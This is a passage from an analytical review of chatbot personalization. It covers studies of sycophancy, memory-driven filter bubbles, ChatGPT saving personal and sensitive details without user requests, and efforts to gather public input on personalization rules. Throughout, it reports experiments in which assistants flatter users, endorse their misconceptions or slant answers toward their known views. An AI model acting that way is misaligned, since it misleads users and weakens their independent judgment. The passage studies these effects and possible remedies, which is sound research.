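The two studies appear to disagree about what users want, since participants in the second found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) helps to reconcile them. In this study, 398 people used one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails. They rated a version instructed to put accuracy before agreement as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the two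 deliberately sycophantic versions above the ordinary one. Users seem to dislike it when an assistant agrees much less than they are used to, but they seem to gain little from extra flattery. In terms of the invented example, the bonus stops growing at some point, and ordinary assistants may already be near that point.

Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between the versions in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the finished emails. Each study had about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could have missed a modest effect.

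### Filter bubbles

A filter bubble is the narrowing of what a person sees when a system selects content to fit them. Early evidence suggested that chatbots can have a similar effect. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma et al., 2024) compared AI-based conversational search with ordinary web search in two experiments. People using conversational search asked more questions that invited confirmation, so they encountered more material that agreed with them and their opinions became more polarized. This happened without the system building a profile of them. A chatbot that openly took the user's side could make the effect worse. Adding references or having the chatbot argue the other side did little to help.

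Results from newer experiments are more mixed. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 conversations between people and language models with earlier deliberative polls, in which a sample of the public discusses an issue at length. About 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views, and opinions shifted in much the same way as in the polls. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots simply repeat people's opinions back to them. Conlon and Schwardmann also describe an experiment by Rathje and others on four divisive political issues. Standard models had no effect on attitudes, but models told to be sycophantic or the opposite sometimes did.

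However, Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help, and Conlon and Schwardmann read the results as a sign that AI can strengthen confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already thinks. But *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that chatbot conversations can reduce polarization when they include disagreement from a person's own side or agreement from the other.

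None of these experiments followed people whose assistant had learned their politics over months of use. A personalized filter bubble would take that long to form, and most participants had only one or a few conversations. Models do slant their answers toward a known user, and slanted answers can sometimes change opinions, but none of these studies tracked the same people from months of personalization through to a change in their opinions. We therefore can't tell from this evidence whether memory is already creating filter bubbles.

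### Reducing sycophancy without giving up personalization

Researchers have measured the benefits of personalization much less than the risks. Wang and colleagues asked people to rate how useful replies were and found that large changes in a model's behavior did not bring proportional changes in usefulness. They add that some changes they count as risks may be welcome in other settings, such as adapting to a user's mood in a conversation meant to comfort. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) likewise reports that whether personalization weakens a model's independence depends on the model's role.

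One remedy is to have the model first consider whether it needs the user's information to answer. When Wang and colleagues tested this, it nearly eliminated irrelevant personal details, raising Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 15.6 to 91. It helped much less with sycophancy and the share of useful options. GPT-5.4-mini's sycophancy score, where higher is better, rose from 20.3 to 48, compared with 99.5 without any personal information, and its share of useful options rose only from 39.1% to 45.4%.

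Developers can also change what goes into memory. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems, using conversations in which a user had expressed a misconception. The models were more sycophantic with the memory systems than with the plain chat history, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from a conversation. The paper proposes keeping the assistant's side of the conversation and storing a summary of the history. This would plausibly help, because otherwise the memory may record a user's mistaken belief without the assistant's correction.

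Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the profile when a question calls for factual correction. They did not test this directly, but they found that a profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question. A system that withholds profiles has to recognize which questions are factual, and many, like the one about tariffs and prices, are only partly factual. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) can test such judgments by checking whether a model ignores, limits, updates or uses a memory as the situation requires.

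Training can also make assistants more agreeable. Developers increasingly use one model to grade another's answers, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that an AI-written grading guide for "supportiveness" rewarded answers that "validate their views." They trained a small model on guides for 20 such values, chosen as likely to encourage sycophancy, and on guides for the opposite values. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the first set. Rewording the guides takes little effort, and the assistant can still remember personal details, such as that a user is vegetarian.

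The simplest remedy is to instruct the assistant to put accuracy first. In Naveed and Fain's tests, this raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 59.6% to 81.9% when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. But people found this version less respectful and less satisfying, so a company that adopts it may get lower ratings from its users.

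## Who controls personalization, and what the public said when asked

An assistant told to put accuracy first may please its users less, so it matters who gives that instruction. At present the company makes most of these decisions. It sets the defaults, decides what the system stores, and chooses which settings users can change. In November 2023 a research team asked members of the public what rules they would set. Most mentioned privacy or control over their own data, and nearly half mentioned truthfulness.

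### One hundred people answer OpenAI's question

The team was Generative Social Choice, one of the ten that OpenAI had funded. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, recruited 100 US residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The sample roughly matched the US population by age, sex and race. (A later version of the paper replaces this pilot with a survey on abortion.)

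Participants first read that chatbots of the time kept nothing between conversations, and that future ones might use earlier chats and facts such as a user's age or location. They then responded to three scenarios. In one, a user asks for last week's news, and the chatbot has information about which party they favor. In another, a user who seems to suffer from depression asks about World War II. In the last, a woman whose recent symptoms could mean she is pregnant asks which wine goes with fish.

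Participants then wrote about the trade-offs of personalization, the rules they would impose on every chatbot company, and the best arguments for and against those rules. Finally, they rated how well each of six sample statements captured their full opinion. GPT-4 had written the statements without seeing anyone's answers.

The team wanted five statements that together represented the whole group, and majority voting is bad at producing such a set. Suppose 60 of 100 people care most about privacy, 20 about accuracy and 20 about humor. If everyone votes separately on each statement, the privacy majority can choose all five. Under proportional representation, each statement represents a fifth of the people, so three are about privacy, one is about accuracy and one is about humor.

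The method works in rounds:

1. GPT-4 writes several candidate statements based on the opinions of the people still in the pool.
2. GPT-4 predicts how each of those people would rate each candidate, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("perfectly").
3. The program looks up each candidate's twentieth-highest predicted rating and picks the candidate for which that number is highest. The winner is the statement that does most for the least satisfied of its 20 best supporters.
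4. The program takes those 20 supporters out of the pool and starts again with everyone else, until it has five statements.

If GPT-4 did both of its jobs perfectly, this method would mathematically guarantee that no like-minded group of 20 people goes entirely unrepresented, even if nobody had thought of the group's preferred statement beforehand. When 20 people would all rate some possible statement at least "mostly," the program could choose that statement in the first round that removes any of them, because all 20 are still in the pool when the round begins. It would choose a different statement only if that statement's twentieth-strongest supporter rated it at least as highly. Any member of the group removed in that round must therefore rate the chosen statement at least "mostly." The guarantee is modest, though, since one satisfied member of the group is enough to meet it.

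GPT-4 is imperfect at both predicting ratings and writing statements. To test its predictions, the team hid each participant's six ratings one at a time and had the model estimate the hidden one. Across 600 tests, the estimate was typically within one step of the real rating. Writing the statements was harder. When GPT-4 saw everyone's opinions at once, it tended to produce bland text meant to satisfy everybody, so the team also gave it the opinions of small groups of like-minded people. GPT-4 wrote four of the final five statements from these groups' opinions.

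### Four statements on privacy and control, one on truthfulness

Each statement named "the most important rule for chatbot personalization," with a reason and an example. In paraphrase, the rules were:

- Give users control over how far personalization goes and which data they supply. Someone might tell a health chatbot about their diet but withhold more sensitive details.
- Always let users choose whether the chatbot remembers their data. Someone might not want their past travels to prompt vacation suggestions.
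- Put privacy and data security first, and collect and use data only with explicit consent.
- Do not give false or misleading information, for instance when a user asks for medical advice.
- Emphasize privacy and require consent for data collection, in order to protect people's security and mental health.

None of the five statements rules out personalization. OpenAI had asked how far personalization should go, and four of the statements amount to saying it should go as far as the user allows.

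A new sample of 100 US residents then rated the five statements. The team assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the total rating. Seventy-five people said their assigned statement captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly." Nobody rated another statement higher than the one they were assigned. Of the seven who gave lower ratings, four did not trust companies to respect users' privacy choices or keep their data safe, and three thought the advantages of using all available data outweighed the risks to privacy.

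The repetition among the statements surprised Fish and colleagues, so they checked the first group's written answers to see whether GPT-4 had invented it. Of the 100 participants, 61 had raised privacy or data security and 38 had suggested user control. Since 72 had raised at least one of these, it seems reasonable that four of the five statements did too.

The same count shows that the list understates concern about truthfulness. Nearly half of the sample (48 people) brought it up unprompted, but only one of the five statements is about it, so a reader who saw only the statements might conclude that a fifth of Americans worry about it. Of those 48 people, 32 had also raised privacy or control. Because the method counts each person toward a single statement, someone who cared about truthfulness as well as privacy or control would probably end up in a privacy group.

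### What the pilot leaves open

The sample was small and consisted of people who take surveys online. With 100 raters, the 75% figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points. A high score was also fairly easy to reach, because each person needed to like only one statement in five, and few people object to a rule against misleading information. The second group did not rate a rival list, so the result shows that people accepted these statements, but not that the method produced better ones than a competent pollster would have.

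The introduction that Fish and colleagues gave participants may have steered them toward privacy and control, although the researchers believe it did not. It described a chatbot that might know where people live and how old they are, and mentioned that some consider such personalization risky. In all three scenarios, the chatbot also used something it had learned in earlier conversations. Participants were also judging a feature that hardly existed at the time. Someone who has since used an assistant with memory for a year might value its convenience more, or might have found new reasons to dislike it.

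The biggest gap concerns viewpoints. The first 100 participants responded to a scenario about party-leaning news, but the paper gives no totals for their answers, although other researchers could count them from the full published responses. The five statements do not settle the matter either, because a person could agree with all of them and still want news from their own side, or object strongly to it. The truthfulness statement forbids falsehood, but the experiments on personalized answers found much more slant and omission than error. An assistant could follow all five statements and still give the tariff supporter a one-sided answer, if the supporter had agreed to the use of their data and every sentence was true.

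### Who decides what ChatGPT remembers

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how much control users have in practice. They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, most of them European and about a third American. The participants used their right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, to obtain their ChatGPT histories, then donated them to the study. Sixty-five of the histories contained saved memories, 2,050 in total.

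ChatGPT had created 96% of these entries without a detected request from the user. The researchers detected requests by searching the message before each entry for words such as "remember," "save" and "add to memory." This search would miss requests phrased differently, such as "keep in mind that I'm left-handed," and might count a remark like "I can't remember the title" as a request. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but such errors are unlikely to overturn such a lopsided result. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a similar share, 95.36%, in a larger set of 7,051 memory updates.

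The researchers had GPT-4o label the entries. It marked 28% as containing personal data as the GDPR defines it, most often a name, and 7% as containing data in the law's "special categories," such as health and religion. Over half the participants had at least one such sensitive entry, and 35% had one about their health. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive details unless the user explicitly asked. Even if all 84 requests in the data had concerned sensitive matters, ChatGPT would still have saved around 60 sensitive entries without being asked. The labels are rough. On a sample that two researchers also labeled by hand, GPT-4o's labels matched theirs 74% of the time.

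GPT-4o also classified 52% of the entries as containing psychological information. Much of this was less intrusive than it sounds, because the category included any preference, goal, plan, feeling or belief, and even the fact that a user had just learned what a Gantt chart is. Other entries were intimate. One recorded that a user felt lonely despite having friends and family, and another that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had little access to doctors and little money. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* examined 12,112 memories from 766 people and found a similar mixture, with most mundane and a small fraction sensitive.

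GPT-4o classified 77% of the entries as stating or paraphrasing something in the user's history, and 9% as having weak support or none. Some of that 9% may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to. Others were guesses. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is harmless and probably right, but a system could also record that a user favors a religion or political party just because they asked about it.

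OpenAI's documentation says ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, so the 96% figure does not show that the company broke its own rules. But the figure fits poorly with another line from the documentation, quoted in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*: "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers." Users' control is mainly the ability to turn memory off or correct the system afterward. This satisfies the pilot's rule about choosing whether the chatbot remembers anything, but it does not amount to consent before collection. Dash and colleagues studied only the saved notes. Users have even less say at the outset over the newer summary of past chats, because ChatGPT writes it entirely on its own.

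There is still a good argument for automatic memory. Only 25 participants in the study asked ChatGPT to save or change anything. If it had waited for instructions, it would have remembered nothing about most participants, and people cannot always predict which details will be useful later. Users would also find it tiresome to be asked for permission every time. Anthropic's default for Claude, which is to collect ordinary details automatically but not sensitive ones, is a reasonable compromise.

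Dash and colleagues propose a tool on the user's side that warns people when a message would reveal something sensitive and suggests another wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. In their test, more than 94% of the rewritten messages no longer tied the sensitive fact to the user. But the assistant then knows less about the person it is advising, which may matter in cases like the cannabis example.

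Consent also applies to uses of conversations other than personalization, such as training models. According to *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, every major provider has trained its models on consumer chats by default since Anthropic changed its policy in September 2025. Users can opt out, but at Google this generally means losing saved chats. Many participants in the 2023 pilot would presumably object to that trade-off.

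### What OpenAI did with public input

In January 2024, OpenAI reported that many teams in the grant program had found that opinions changed often, even from day to day, and that some had found people recruited online to be more optimistic about AI than others. Both findings are reasons to be cautious about a pilot that surveyed an online sample over two days. OpenAI also announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for collecting public views on model behavior and incorporating them into its models.

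OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports the main result, from a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on contentious matters and explained their choices, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

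The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the document. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5 had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it applied the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect that training. OpenAI also never showed participants the rule changes it derived from their answers, so they could not object if it had misunderstood them.

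OpenAI wrote that "the boundaries of personalization" should reflect a wide range of views, but the study was poorly suited to finding out those views. Its prompts came from hypothetical users with no history, and participants compared answers to one prompt at a time. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of the Model Spec that OpenAI used to generate the prompts. The list includes fairness, objectivity, empathy and political manipulation, but not memory or consent.

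One proposal came close to personalization. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, reports that many participants wanted the model to produce more political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale individualized political targeting, though it clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update* also reports that OpenAI declined the proposal for this reason. Tailored political content differs somewhat from personalization, because a campaign might order it for other people to read, but the worry about persuasion fitted to the individual applies to both.

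The refusal is defensible because people who compare a few answers to one prompt cannot see how millions of targeted messages would affect an election. OpenAI said that its study had not captured such wider effects. The refusal also confirms that the company treats public input as advice. OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the rankings and made the final decision, and it said in advance that public input was less likely to change the rules with the highest authority. None of the changes in OwnYourAI's summary affects what ChatGPT remembers, when it asks for consent, or how far its answers adapt to the user. On this evidence, three years of work on public input had little direct effect on personalization.

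### Whether the public should set the limits

In *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, who were also in the grant program, designed a platform on which users could deliberate and vote on issues including how much personalization they want from systems such as ChatGPT. Their experiments, however, were about how varied the people in AI-generated images should be when a user asks for a "CEO" or a "nurse." The participants were people with disabilities and people from the Global South.

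The experiments are still relevant because the team varied the voting rules. Some groups ranked the options, while others used quadratic voting, in which each extra vote for an option requires more tokens than the last (one vote takes one token, two take four, three take nine). Some groups gave everyone equal tokens and others did not. Different combinations produced different winners. Participants considered quadratic voting with equal tokens the most democratic. In a public vote on personalization, whoever picked the voting rule would likewise have some influence over the result.

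A rule based on collective preferences may serve individuals less well than it serves the group. Hitzig and colleagues had participants write and rate criteria for good answers, used these criteria to score new answers, and checked the scores against people's rankings. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of comparisons but predicted individual choices only a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the difference arises because averaging removes random noise, but people also disagreed about what they wanted. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny (the marriage of one man to several women) in rural Senegal, one positively rated criterion told the model to avoid religious commentary unless asked, while another told it to include relevant Islamic context, and no single answer can fully satisfy both. OpenAI has suggested that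 future work could define several defaults reflecting different perspectives, which would let users choose among options the public had helped write.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works on public participation in AI, is more skeptical about applying collective rules to personal assistants. CIP's *Community Models* describes how it helped communities write principles for their own chatbots. Members proposed principles and voted on them, and CIP kept only those with high support in every opinion group. The chatbot checked each draft answer against these principles. Three of the communities were Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers, and people returning to society after long prison terms. All three got a working model, but their members used it very little.

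CIP concluded that collective governance is most useful where no individual can control the outcome, as when a school district introduces AI tutors or a hospital uses AI to help decide which patients to treat first. With a personal assistant, people can ask for what they want. This argument is convincing for matters of taste, such as whether an assistant should suggest vegetarian recipes.

The low usage is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the community chatbots had to compete with ChatGPT, and CIP also blames poor distribution. The group of former prisoners wanted their chatbot to recommend contacting a lawyer before a parole officer. CIP thinks an outside panel of experts would probably have missed this priority, and individual prompting might have missed it too, because a newly released person might not know to ask for it.

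CIP's argument also depends on users knowing what their assistant is doing. Users cannot use a prompt to correct a slant they have not noticed, and in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, many people described a chatbot that was taking their side as objective. A prompt also cannot change a company's default of storing sensitive facts or training on conversations. Users may be able to opt out, but the company decides what happens to everyone who never opens the settings. In these respects a personal assistant is much like CIP's school district, because one organization makes a decision that applies to many people.
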